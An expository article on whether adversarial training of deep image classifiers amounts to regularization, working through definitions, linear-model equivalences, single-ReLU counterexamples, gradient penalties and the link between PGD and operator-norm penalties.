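# Is adversarial training of deep networks just regularization?

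## What adversarial training is and what "regularization" can mean

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network that classifies images, to inputs that have been changed slightly to mislead it, with the aim of making it resistant to such changes. The changes can be too slight for a person to notice. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), reprints an example in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Shifting every input value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the network's error changes the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence.

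Many researchers describe adversarial training as a form of regularization, which means techniques that help a model do well on new data, not only on the data it was trained on. This description is provably correct for certain linear models. It is less clear whether it is correct for deep networks, partly because "regularization" has several meanings and partly because "is a form of" can mean anything from an algebraic equality to a loose resemblance.

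### Training on worst cases

Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. Clean training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimization, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over n training examples:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Adversarial training puts the largest loss in a small ball around each input in place of the loss at the input itself:

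min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

Adversarial training perturbs the input but keeps its label. This is a min-max problem in which the inner maximization finds the worst perturbation δ for the current network and the outer minimization fits the parameters to it. The radius ε is the largest perturbation size allowed. At ε = 0, the problem reduces to clean training.

A radius only has meaning with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a vector. The max norm is the largest absolute entry, so a max-norm ball of radius ε lets each pixel value change by up to ε independently of the others. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, describe the max norm as the usual choice in practice. A Euclidean ball limits the overall length of the perturbation.

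Each norm has a dual norm, which is the largest change that a perturbation of size one can cause in a linear function. For the function 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃, the max-norm perturbation of size ε that changes the output most moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, for a total change of (3 + 1 + 2)ε = 6ε. The dual of the max norm is therefore the sum of absolute values. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so a Euclidean perturbation of size ε changes the same function by at most √14 ε, about 3.7ε. The sum of absolute values grows large in high dimension. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If a linear function gives each of them a weight of plus or minus 0.01, shifting every value by 0.03 can move the output by about 0.92, although each value contributes only 0.0003.

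For a deep network of practical size, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training relies on an approximation, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the input or at a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD moves the point back to the nearest point in the ball. After a few repetitions, the training algorithm updates the parameters on the resulting perturbed input. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the inner maximum. Some theorems on adversarial training concern the exact maximum and others concern training with PGD, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

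Clean accuracy is the share of original test inputs that a trained classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack, and it is meaningful only for a stated attack and radius. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one failed. Researchers therefore usually report results against AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and count an input as robust only if all four fail. One of the four uses no gradients, which helps detect networks that resist gradient-based attacks only because their gradients are misleading.

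### What regularization means

The oldest meaning of regularization in machine learning is an added penalty. In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) first describe regularization loosely as controlling how well a model generalizes by trading fit against complexity. For their theorems, they define it more narrowly as minimizing g(y − Xβ) + h(β) over the coefficients β of a linear model, where g measures error and h measures complexity. With squared error as g, choosing the squared Euclidean norm of β as h gives ridge regression. Choosing the sum of absolute values gives the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

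The meaning of "regularization" became broader in deep learning. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville define it as any change to the training method that is meant to lower the error on new data but not the error on the training data. In their taxonomy *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017) consider this definition too narrow, because a penalty on the weights sometimes lowers the training error as well. They define regularization as any supplementary technique that aims at better results on the test set.

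That is roughly current usage. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, count data augmentation, pruning, dropout and early stopping as regularization, along with penalties. In their experiments on ten datasets, adding a penalty term improved performance only on the numerical datasets, batch normalization helped only on the image datasets, and in many cases the technique being tested made performance worse. A technique is classed as regularization because of its purpose, whether or not it works.

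Mathematicians who study inverse problems use "regularization" more strictly. An inverse problem asks for an unknown x given a measurement y = Ax, and it is ill-posed when A has no inverse or when the inverse magnifies small measurement errors without limit. Regularizing means replacing the unstable inverse with a stable one. The standard method, Tikhonov regularization, minimizes ½‖Ax − y‖² + (α/2)‖x‖². If A scales some direction by σ = 0.01, the plain inverse multiplies noise in that direction by 1/σ = 100, while Tikhonov's method multiplies it by σ/(σ² + α), which is about 0.99 for α = 0.01. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, require that each reconstruction depend continuously on the data, and call the method convergent if its error also goes to zero as the noise does. They claim that adversarial training is a convergent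 regularization in this sense. Their setting is the reconstruction of signals from linear measurements, so the claim is not evidence about image classifiers.

These meanings are treated as one because ridge regression satisfies all of them. It adds a penalty on the weights, and it typically fits the training data slightly worse but new data better. It also replaces XᵀX, which may not be invertible, with XᵀX + αI, which is always invertible when α is positive. Apart from the scaling of α, ridge regression is Tikhonov's method.

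Whether adversarial training counts as regularization depends on which meaning is used. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville include it in their textbook chapter on regularization because it can reduce error on the original, unperturbed test set. But in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) trained networks at increasing perturbation radii on standard image benchmarks, and found that the gap between training and test loss shrank while clean accuracy fell. They note that a classifier that gives the same output for every input has no gap and is useless. Adversarial training therefore regularized these networks if regularization means shrinking the gap, but not if it means reducing clean test error. It meets the textbook definition again if test error means error under attack, but that changes which error one is trying to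 reduce.

### An identity that holds for every model

The penalty sense seems to offer a quick answer. For any parameters θ and any training example,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) = ℓ(θ; x, y) + [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) − ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

The adversarial loss equals the clean loss plus the worst-case increase in loss. This increase is never negative, because δ = 0 lies in the ball. So adversarial training is clean training plus a nonnegative penalty, for every network, loss, norm and radius.

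If the claim that adversarial training is regularization rests on this identity alone, it is true but uninformative, because any objective A can be written as any other objective B plus the difference A − B. For example, training with squared error is training with cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) plus a correction, and we learn nothing about squared error from writing it that way. The bracketed term is never negative, but the same holds for every loss that is at least as large as the clean loss.

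Kukačka and colleagues split the training objective into an error function, which compares predictions with the targets, and a regularization term, which may depend on anything except the targets. The worst-case loss increase generally depends on the label y, so it doesn't meet their definition of a regularization term. Their taxonomy still includes training on adversarial examples, but as a transformation of the training data rather than a penalty.

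The identity becomes informative once we prove something further about the bracket. For linear regression with absolute error, for example, the bracket equals ε times the dual norm of the coefficients, whatever the data. This result is specific to that model and loss and does not follow from the identity alone.

### What the term depends on, and how much the claim asserts

Claims that adversarial training adds a term to the training loss differ in what that term depends on. A parameter penalty, such as the squared size of the weights, depends only on the network's parameters θ. A data-dependent penalty also depends on the training inputs, and sometimes the labels, so the same network can incur a large penalty on one dataset and a small one on another. When people call adversarial training regularization without meaning either kind of penalty, they must mean that it has some effect, such as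 narrowing the range of functions the network can fit, or that it changes the objective or the training distribution.

They also differ in strength. The strongest claim is that the two objectives are equal for all parameters. Bertsimas and Copenhaver reserve the word "equivalence" for this case, and they also require the equality to hold for every possible vector of errors, so that it doesn't depend on a particular dataset. Equal objectives have equal gradients wherever gradients exist, so the same optimizer started from the same point would follow the same path.

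A claim that the two objectives share their minimizers is weaker. The objectives may differ everywhere else, so the claim may not apply to a deep network that stops training short of a minimum. Equality to first order at small radius is weaker still. It means that the difference between the objectives shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero. When the loss is smooth, adversarial training is equal in this sense to training with a penalty on the input gradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. First-order equality does not specify how small the radius must be, which depends on how sharply the loss curves.

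A penalized loss can also be an upper bound on the adversarial loss. Reducing it then limits the adversarial loss, but minimizing the two losses can give quite different solutions. Bertsimas and Copenhaver study least squares regression in which an adversary may change every entry of the data by up to λ, with the square root of the summed squared errors as the loss. They show that the worst-case loss is at least the ordinary loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of absolute coefficients, and at most the ordinary loss plus √m times that penalty, where m is the number of data points. With 10,000 points, the two penalties differ by a factor of 100. They also prove that, when equivalence fails, the robust problem and the penalized problem may have no solution in common at any penalty strength. These results are for linear models, so a bound for a deep network deserves at least as much caution.

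The weakest claim is that two training methods produce networks with similar accuracy or similarly smooth outputs, though nobody has derived one objective from the other. Evidence for this claim can be useful, particularly to someone who wants a substitute for PGD training that takes less compute, but it applies only to the networks and datasets in the experiment.

This grid classifies the claims already mentioned, and a few others, by both distinctions. A dash means that none of these works makes a claim about that combination.

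| Strength of the claim | Term depends on parameters only | Term depends on parameters and data | No separate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal objectives for all parameters | Linear regression, absolute error (Bertsimas and Copenhaver) | Total variation term, for certain losses (Lunk and colleagues) | — |
| Same minimizers | Follows wherever the objectives are equal | Follows wherever the objectives are equal | — |
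| Equal to first order at small radius | — | Input-gradient penalties, for smooth losses | — |
| Bound | Linear least squares (Bertsimas and Copenhaver) | — | Bound on the train-test gap (Wen and colleagues) |
| Similar behavior | — | Total variation term on small images (Lunk and colleagues) | Smaller train-test gap (Wen and colleagues) |

One paper can fall into several cells. Lunk and colleagues study a total variation term that measures how far the classifier's output can move toward the wrong class within the ball, averaged over the data. For the absolute-error loss, adding this term to the clean loss is the same as adversarial training. For other losses, they call the two only "loosely equivalent" and report very similar results from both methods in experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

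In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) make the stronger claim that adversarial training of deep networks is equivalent to penalizing how much the network can stretch a perturbation near the training inputs. Their result concerns PGD with a loss that compares the network's raw class scores on clean and perturbed inputs. The usual classification loss compares the network's output with the label instead, so the theorem is narrower than the title suggests and doesn't cover the procedure most practitioners run.

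## The view that it is a penalty on the parameters

The most literal version of the claim is that adversarial training adds a parameter penalty to the clean loss, just as weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights. For this to be true, one fixed formula in the parameters would have to give the worst-case increase in loss for every training set. Linear regression with absolute error has such a formula, but there is none if we change the loss function or replace the linear model with a single nonlinear neuron.

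### Linear models

A linear model predicts wᵀx + b, and a perturbation δ changes that prediction by wᵀδ. If δ has norm at most ε, the largest change is s = ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. Since s depends on the weights and ε but not on the example, the inner maximization over thousands of input values reduces to choosing one number between −s and s.

Write r for the residual, the target minus the prediction. With absolute loss, the worst shift moves the prediction straight away from the target, and the loss goes from |r| to |r| + s. Averaging over the training set gives

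(1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε‖w‖*

The added term is a true parameter penalty. For a max-norm ball it is the Lasso penalty, and for a Euclidean ball it is the Euclidean length of w. The equality holds because the absolute value has the same slope everywhere, so an extra error of s adds s to the loss however large the error was before.

Squared loss doesn't have this property. The worst-case loss is (|r| + s)², which expands to r² + 2s|r| + s², and the average over the training set is

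(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖* · (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖*²

For a Euclidean ball, the last term is the ridge penalty with strength ε². The middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the average size of the residuals, so the same weights are penalized more on a dataset they fit badly.

In classification with labels of +1 and −1, the margin m is y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by s. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − m), becomes max(0, 1 − m + s), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), becomes log(1 + e⁻ᵐ⁺ˢ). Since s depends on the norm of the weights, the norm is now inside the loss, and how much it adds depends on the slope of the loss at each example's margin.

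A max-norm perturbation can shift the earlier function 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ by up to 6ε, so s = 0.6 when ε = 0.1. At the input (1, 1, 0) the prediction is 2. If the target is 2.5, the worst perturbation lowers the prediction to 1.4 and raises the absolute error from 0.5 to 1.1. The table gives the same calculation for four losses, each at two examples.

| Loss | Example | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
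|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | residual 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Absolute | residual 2 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared | residual 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.96 |
| Squared | residual 2 | 4.00 | 6.76 | 2.76 |
| Hinge | margin 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Hinge | margin 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | margin 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Logistic | margin 2 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The weights and the radius are the same in all eight rows. The increase is the same at both examples only for absolute loss, so for the other three losses no function of the weights alone can give the right increase at both.

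The difference matters most when a classifier fits its data well. A weight penalty keeps pulling the weights toward zero however good the fit, while the adversarial term fades as the margins grow. Suppose that some w classifies every training example correctly even after the worst perturbation, so that m − s is positive for every example. Multiplying w by ten multiplies m − s by ten, which lowers the adversarial logistic loss. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow without limit but never reaches it, so adversarial training has no minimizer. Clean logistic loss plus any positive multiple of ‖w‖ does have one, with finite weights. In the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) describes the same growth in clean training, where the logistic loss on linearly separable classes can tend to zero only as the norm of the weights goes to infinity.

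### One budget for the whole dataset

Ridge regression and the Lasso both use squared errors, and both have a reputation for being equivalent to robust regression. The table seems to contradict this because the equalities behind the reputation involve a different adversary.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver let the adversary add a matrix Δ to the whole data matrix X, in which each row is an example and each column a feature. A single limit λ applies to Δ as a whole. In their central theorem, the size of Δ is the largest ratio g(Δβ)/h(β) over all coefficient vectors β, where g measures the error and h is any norm on the coefficients. This is called an induced norm, and it measures how far Δ can move the predictions relative to the size of the coefficients. The theorem is that, for every β,

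max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ λ of g(y − (X + Δ)β) = g(y − Xβ) + λh(β)

By the triangle inequality, the left side can't exceed the right. The adversary reaches this bound by choosing a Δ that lengthens the vector of residuals without changing its direction. This Δ perturbs each example in proportion to its residual, so it leaves perfectly fitted examples unchanged and perturbs the worst-fitted example most.

With the Euclidean length of the residual vector as g and the sum of absolute coefficients as h, the right side is the Lasso objective, except that the Lasso squares the length. They follow the usual convention of treating the two as the same problem, and note that the squared version needs more complicated sets of perturbations. The adversary may change each feature's column by a Euclidean length of at most λ. With 10,000 examples and λ = 1, it can shift a feature by 0.01 in every example, or by 1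 in a single example and not at all in the rest. In adversarial training, by contrast, each example has its own ball of radius ε, so the adversary can't change one image by more than ε by changing another by less.

Since h can be any norm, the theorem can produce any norm as a penalty, and one may suspect that the penalty appears only because it was built into the definition of Δ's size. Bertsimas and Copenhaver anticipate this objection for the Lasso, showing that the same set of perturbations results if one starts from the number of nonzero coefficients instead of the sum of their absolute values. That is a good reply in this case, but the theorem still needs a measure of Δ's size that matches the loss.

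When the measure of perturbation size doesn't match the loss, equality usually fails. Suppose the error is a p-norm of the residuals (p = 1 sums absolute errors, p = 2 is the Euclidean length, p = ∞ takes the largest error) and the size of Δ is the q-norm of its entries. The worst-case loss equals the clean loss plus a norm of the coefficients if p = q, or if p is 1 or ∞. Otherwise, for any nonzero coefficients, the worst-case loss is strictly below the best upper bound of this form for almost every vector of residuals. The penalized loss then gives only upper and lower bounds, as in the least-squares case with the factor of √m, and the strength of the penalty no longer corresponds directly to the size of the perturbations.

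Their catalogue also includes the adversary used in deep learning, which has a separate limit for each row. The adversarial loss then equals the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty for the sum of absolute errors, as derived above, and for the largest single error, but for no p-norm in between, which excludes least squares. For example, if the residuals are 0.5 and 2 and the adversary increases each by s = 0.6, the root of the summed squares rises from 2.06 to 2.82, an increase of 0.76, while the matching penalty is √2 × 0.6 = 0.85. The increase equals the penalty only when all the residuals are the same size. For some linear classifiers, the equality also holds when the limit applies to the average over the data, as in results stated with the Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another).

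### Squared loss as training proceeds

The cross term makes adversarial least squares different from ridge regression, but the two might still arrive at the same weights. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, works out when they do. The paper analyzes a linear model with perturbations limited to a Euclidean ball, inputs from a single Gaussian distribution, and stochastic gradient descent that uses a fresh example at every step. Its results apply in the limit of many input dimensions.

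Gaussian data simplify the cross term. The residuals are then Gaussian too, and the mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable centered at zero is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation. If E is the root-mean-square error and N the Euclidean length of the weights, the expected adversarial loss (using half the squared error) is

½E² + 0.80 ε E N + ½ε²N²

The data now enter only through E. Differentiating gives the gradient of ridge regression, with two changes. The learning rate is larger by a factor of 1 + 0.80 εq, where q = N/E, and the ridge strength is

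(ε² + 0.80 ε/q) / (1 + 0.80 εq)

This effective strength falls as q rises. At ε = 0.1 it is about 0.16 when the length of the weight vector is half the size of the error (q = 0.5), 0.01 at q = 10, and 0.0012 at q = 100. A run that starts with small weights and a large error therefore begins with a strong pull toward zero, which weakens as the fit improves, whereas ordinary weight decay keeps its coefficient fixed. Sabelli also analyzes ridge regression with the learning rate and the strength adjusted in this way. Over a fixed training time, and as long as the error and the weights stay bounded and away from zero, the gap between its path and that of adversarial training is at most a constant times ε². In simulations the two curves nearly coincide.

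If q settles to a constant, the weights converge to a ridge solution, with the strength that the formula gives for that q. A final strength of 0.01 would keep 99% of the true coefficient along a direction in which the inputs have a variance of 1, and about 9% along a direction with a variance of 0.001. Outside absolute loss, this is the result that best supports the parameter-penalty view, since a ridge penalty leads to the same weights. But the right strength depends on how the inputs vary and on the true coefficients, as well as on the radius.

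In some problems, the penalty strength that matches adversarial training is zero. Sabelli notes that least squares can have a threshold radius below which adversarial training has the same minimizer as clean training. Suppose a single input is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the target equals the input, and the model is wx. Clean training gives w = 1, and so does adversarial training at any radius ε up to √(2/π), about 0.80, because reducing w raises the rest of the adversarial loss by more than it lowers the ε²w² term. Ridge regression with strength α gives w = 1/(1 + α), which is below 1 for every positive α.

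This result depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. On other data, the ratio of the mean absolute error to the root-mean-square error changes with w, so the cross term no longer reduces to a product of E and N. The result also depends on the Euclidean ball, since a max-norm ball would replace N with the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

### One ReLU neuron

Deep networks are not linear, and most use units that are linear only in pieces. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. A network with one such unit and one input is enough to test the claim. Let

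f(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 1)

and use absolute loss, for which linear models satisfy the equality exactly. Set the target to 0 and the radius to 0.1.

At x = 0, every input within the radius is below 1, so the output stays at 0 and the worst-case loss increase is 0. At x = 2, the output is 2, and the worst input, 2.1, raises it to 2.2, so the worst-case loss increase is 0.2. The neuron has the same parameters in both cases, so a penalty that depends only on the parameters has the same value in both and can't equal both increases.

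The same counterexample applies to larger networks, since a deep ReLU network can compute this function with most of its weights set to zero. More generally, with absolute loss and a small radius, the increase in loss at x is roughly ε times the dual norm of the gradient of f at x, so any network that is steeper at one input than at another gives a counterexample. Linear models don't have this problem because their gradient is w everywhere.

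The example rules out equal objectives only when the same penalty formula must apply to every dataset. For a fixed dataset, the worst-case increase in loss is a function of the parameters alone, because the data are constants in the formula. But that formula changes with each new dataset, so the penalty still depends on the data.

A parameter penalty and adversarial training can still have the same minimizers on a given dataset. Suppose a model is a single ReLU with its threshold fixed at 1 and a trainable slope a, and the loss is absolute error. Four of ten training inputs lie above 1.1 and six lie below 0.9, so a perturbation of 0.1 can't carry any input across the threshold. In the worst case, the perturbation adds 0.1|a| to the loss on each of the four upper inputs, whatever the target, and nothing on the six lower ones. The average increase is 0.04|a|, so on this dataset adversarial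 training of the slope is exactly clean training with a penalty of 0.04|a|. But the coefficient 0.04 depends on how many inputs lie above the threshold, so it can change during training if the threshold is trained too.

The parameters alone still give an upper bound on the increase. At any input, the increase is at most ε times the steepest slope of the network, which for this neuron is 0.2. For a deep ReLU network, when perturbations are limited to a Euclidean ball, that slope is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each weight matrix can stretch a vector). This bound can be far too large at a typical input, as it is at x = 0 here, and global spectral-norm penalties have done poorly in experiments as a replacement for adversarial training.

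Unlike adversarial training, weight decay also depends on how a function is written. The functions 2 · max(0, x − 1) and 1 · max(0, 2x − 2) are identical, so an attack does the same damage to both, and adversarial training treats them the same. But the sum of squared parameters, counting the intercept, is 6 for the first and 9 for the second, so weight decay penalizes the second more.

### The weights that clean training selects

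Parameter norms also come up in implicit regularization, which involves no adversary and no added term. When a model has more parameters than training examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, and implicit regularization is the preference of gradient descent for some of these over others. Vardi recounts that in linear regression with squared loss, gradient descent with very small steps converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If it starts from zero, that is the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, so a single function of the weights predicts the solution for every dataset.

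This account also fails for a single ReLU neuron. In linear regression, when training from zero reaches a perfect fit, it finds the one with the smallest norm. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, ask whether training a single neuron from zero similarly minimizes some function R of the weights. The norm still works if the neuron's activation always increases. For a ReLU neuron with three or more inputs, they prove that R must be constant except possibly at zero, so it cannot favor one set of nonzero weights over another.

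The proof starts from a small example with three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), whose targets are 16, 18 and 0. For every γ, the weights (5, −1, t) fit all three perfectly if t is zero or negative, and their norm is smallest at t = 0. Training ends at t = 0 when γ = 0, but near t = −0.04 when γ = 1, −0.11 when γ = 2 and −0.21 when γ = 5.

The third example causes the difference. Early in training the second weight is positive, so the neuron responds to the third input although its target is 0, and the error pushes the third weight down. Later the second weight turns negative, the neuron stops responding to that input, and the third weight stays where it is. Each of these endpoints fits the data perfectly for every positive γ, so each must have the lowest R among the perfect fits. Rotating and rescaling the construction extends this tie to every nonzero weight vector.

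Although an exact account of training in terms of the weights is impossible here, the norm remains a good approximation. For any non-decreasing activation, including ReLU, Vardi and Shamir prove that if training starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit, the norm of the final weights is at most twice the smallest norm that gives a perfect fit. (For the squared norm, which weight decay penalizes, the factor is four.) The bound follows from the triangle inequality, because training never moves the weights farther from the smallest-norm solution than they were at the start. In the paper's example, the final norm is less than 0.1% above the minimum even at γ = 5.

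With a second trainable weight on the neuron's output, a function of the parameters can describe only a preference for the two layers to have equal norms. That result depends partly on an assumption that is supported with simulations rather than proved.

All of this concerns clean training with squared loss, so it is not evidence about what an adversary adds. For clean training of classifiers with logistic loss, Vardi reports a result more favorable to the penalty view. It applies to deep networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once the loss is small enough, the direction of the parameters converges to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the parameter norm while keeping every margin at 1 or more. A stationary point need not be a minimum, and the theorem generally doesn't cover networks with skip connections,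 which are common in practice.

Both ReLU results require one function of the weights to work for all datasets. Vardi and Shamir suggest relaxing this requirement, either by settling for an approximation or by letting the function depend on the data in some simple way. They warn that if the function may depend on the data in any way, one can define it to be 0 at whatever weights training returns and 1 everywhere else. Its minimum would then always match the result of training without explaining it.

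## The view that it is a penalty on local sensitivity

A nonlinear network is steeper at some inputs than at others, so one way to repair the parameter-penalty view is to treat adversarial training as a penalty on the network's steepness at each training input. Calculus shows that adversarial training closely approximates this penalty when the perturbation radius is small and the loss is smooth.

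### The first-order expansion

Write g for the input gradient at a training example (x, y). A perturbation δ changes the loss by gᵀδ plus a remainder, and the largest value of gᵀδ in the ball is ε‖g‖*, where ‖g‖* is the dual norm. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that the remainder is at most (L/2)‖δ‖² for some constant L, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Then

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) = ℓ(θ; x, y) + ε‖g‖* + R, where |R| ≤ Lε²/2

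The term ε‖g‖* has the same form as the penalty for linear regression with absolute error, with g in place of the weights. But g depends on the input, the label and all the parameters, so the penalty depends on the data.

For a max-norm ball, the perturbation that attains ε‖g‖* follows the signs of the gradient, as it followed the signs of the weights in a linear function. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, which made a network classify the panda as a gibbon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives the method from the same duality.

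In the earlier table, a perturbation that lowered the margin by 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1, raised the logistic loss by 0.270, while the first-order formula predicts 0.227. With a radius ten times smaller, the true increase is 0.0231 and the prediction is 0.0227. The error R therefore falls about a hundredfold, from 0.044 to 0.0004.

This penalty uses the norm itself, while the penalty from random noise uses its square. Symmetric random noise makes gᵀδ positive as often as negative, so this term averages to zero and the leading effect is of order ε². An adversary chooses the sign of every coordinate of δ, so the small effects add up instead of canceling.

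*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) differentiates the expansion twice with respect to the parameters and drops the terms that it treats as negligible. The result implies that the optimizer faces sharper curvature in the adversarial loss than in the clean loss, and that the extra curvature grows as the input gradient shrinks. The paper also reports sharper curvature in adversarially trained networks than in clean-trained ones.

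### Gradient penalties and adversarial examples

Gradient penalties are older than the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. In 1991, Drucker and LeCun proposed penalizing the input gradient to improve generalization, a method they called double backpropagation. Training with such a penalty is computationally demanding because it requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to every parameter.

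Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, avoid the second derivative with a finite difference. They call their general penalty DataGrad. For a penalty of strength λ on the sum of absolute input gradients, let d be the sign of the input gradient and φ a small step. The parameter update then follows

(1 − λ/φ) ∇θ ℓ(θ; x, y) + (λ/φ) ∇θ ℓ(θ; x + φd, y)

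which mixes the gradient at the clean input with the gradient at a one-step adversarial example. If λ and φ both equal ε, the clean gradient drops out, and the update is exactly one-step adversarial training at radius ε. Ororbia and colleagues conclude that several earlier methods were optimizing the DataGrad objective all along. This is true only as far as the finite difference is accurate, and for these methods φ is the size of the attack, so the agreement is again a small-radius result.

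They also treat min-max training as a simplification, because it ignores how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. If the inner maximum is exact, ignoring this introduces no error. A small change in the weights can only move the worst perturbation along the surface of the ball, and the loss doesn't change to first order in those directions, since otherwise a neighboring perturbation would give a higher loss. The gradient at the perturbed input is therefore the true gradient of the adversarial loss, which the gradient penalty only approximates.

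Their experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a network of three hidden layers and a one-step attack on each network. At a max-norm radius of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the unregularized network kept 10.8% accuracy, a network with a penalty on the absolute weights kept 30.1%, and the network with the gradient penalty kept 83.7%. The gradient penalty also raised clean accuracy from 98.0% to 98.8%. But the penalty targets this one-step attack, so the result doesn't show how accurate the network would be under PGD.

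In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, with one-step adversarial examples and with PGD, each at many strengths. At matching strengths, training with a gradient penalty or with the corresponding attack gave nearly the same gradient norms, clean accuracy and vulnerability. All the methods, including PGD, reached about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability.

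This is good evidence for the first-order view at small radii. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured vulnerability with perturbations of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 commonly used on CIFAR-10. They warn that higher-order terms may dominate when perturbations are not infinitesimal.

"First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" also proves that, in many ReLU networks with standard random initial weights, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values. In its experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, this growth persisted after training, but strong PGD training removed it. As training continued, the gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A penalty can therefore reduce sensitivity at the training inputs without reducing it much elsewhere.

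### The operator norm and the steps of PGD

The input gradient measures the sensitivity of the loss, but Roth and colleagues measure the sensitivity of the network f through its Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the raw class scores with respect to the inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where each ReLU stays either on or off. Within a region the network is exactly linear, so f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ.

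The operator norm of J is the largest size that Jv can have when v has size one, where a p-norm measures the inputs and a q-norm measures the scores. If both norms are Euclidean, the operator norm is the spectral norm, which equals the largest singular value of J.

Power iteration computes the spectral norm of J by multiplying repeatedly by J and Jᵀ. It starts with a random unit vector v, computes u = Jv and rescales u to length one. The next v is Jᵀu, also rescaled to length one. For example, suppose J stretches the first input coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and v starts with equal weight on both. The ratio of the weights is 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. The estimate ‖Jv‖ goes from 2.24 to 2.98 to 3.00. In a network, multiplying by J corresponds to a forward pass and multiplying by Jᵀ to a backward pass.

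Each PGD step starts with a forward pass that computes the scores at the current perturbed input. The gradient of the attack loss with respect to those scores gives a direction u, and the backward pass computes Jᵀu, which is the input gradient up to scale. PGD then takes the signs of Jᵀu for a max-norm ball or rescales it for a Euclidean one, takes a step of size α in that direction, and projects the result back into the ball.

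Theorem 1 of Roth and colleagues gives four conditions under which the two procedures take identical steps:

- The ball around the input lies inside one linear region. J is then the same at every point PGD visits.
- The attack maximizes the q-norm of f(x + δ) − f(x), the change in the scores. Inside the region this change equals Jδ, so the forward pass gives the same u as power iteration.
- The step size α goes to infinity. A finite step adds the new direction to the current perturbation, but an infinite step followed by projection discards the current perturbation and keeps only the new direction, as power iteration does.
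- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞. For these values of p, the projection leaves the new direction unchanged.

The training objective in the theorem is the clean loss plus λ times the largest score change in the ball. Under the four conditions it becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + λε‖J(xᵢ)‖op ]

where ‖J‖op is the operator norm. The equality of the two objectives is almost immediate, because the largest ‖Jδ‖ in a ball of radius ε is ε‖J‖op by definition. It doesn't need the condition on the step size or the restriction on p and q. What the theorem adds is that the two algorithms produce the same perturbation after any number of steps from matching starting points. That matters because computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard for some pairs of norms, including a max norm on the inputs with a Euclidean norm on the scores. In those cases both procedures may miss the maximum, but they miss it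 in the same way.

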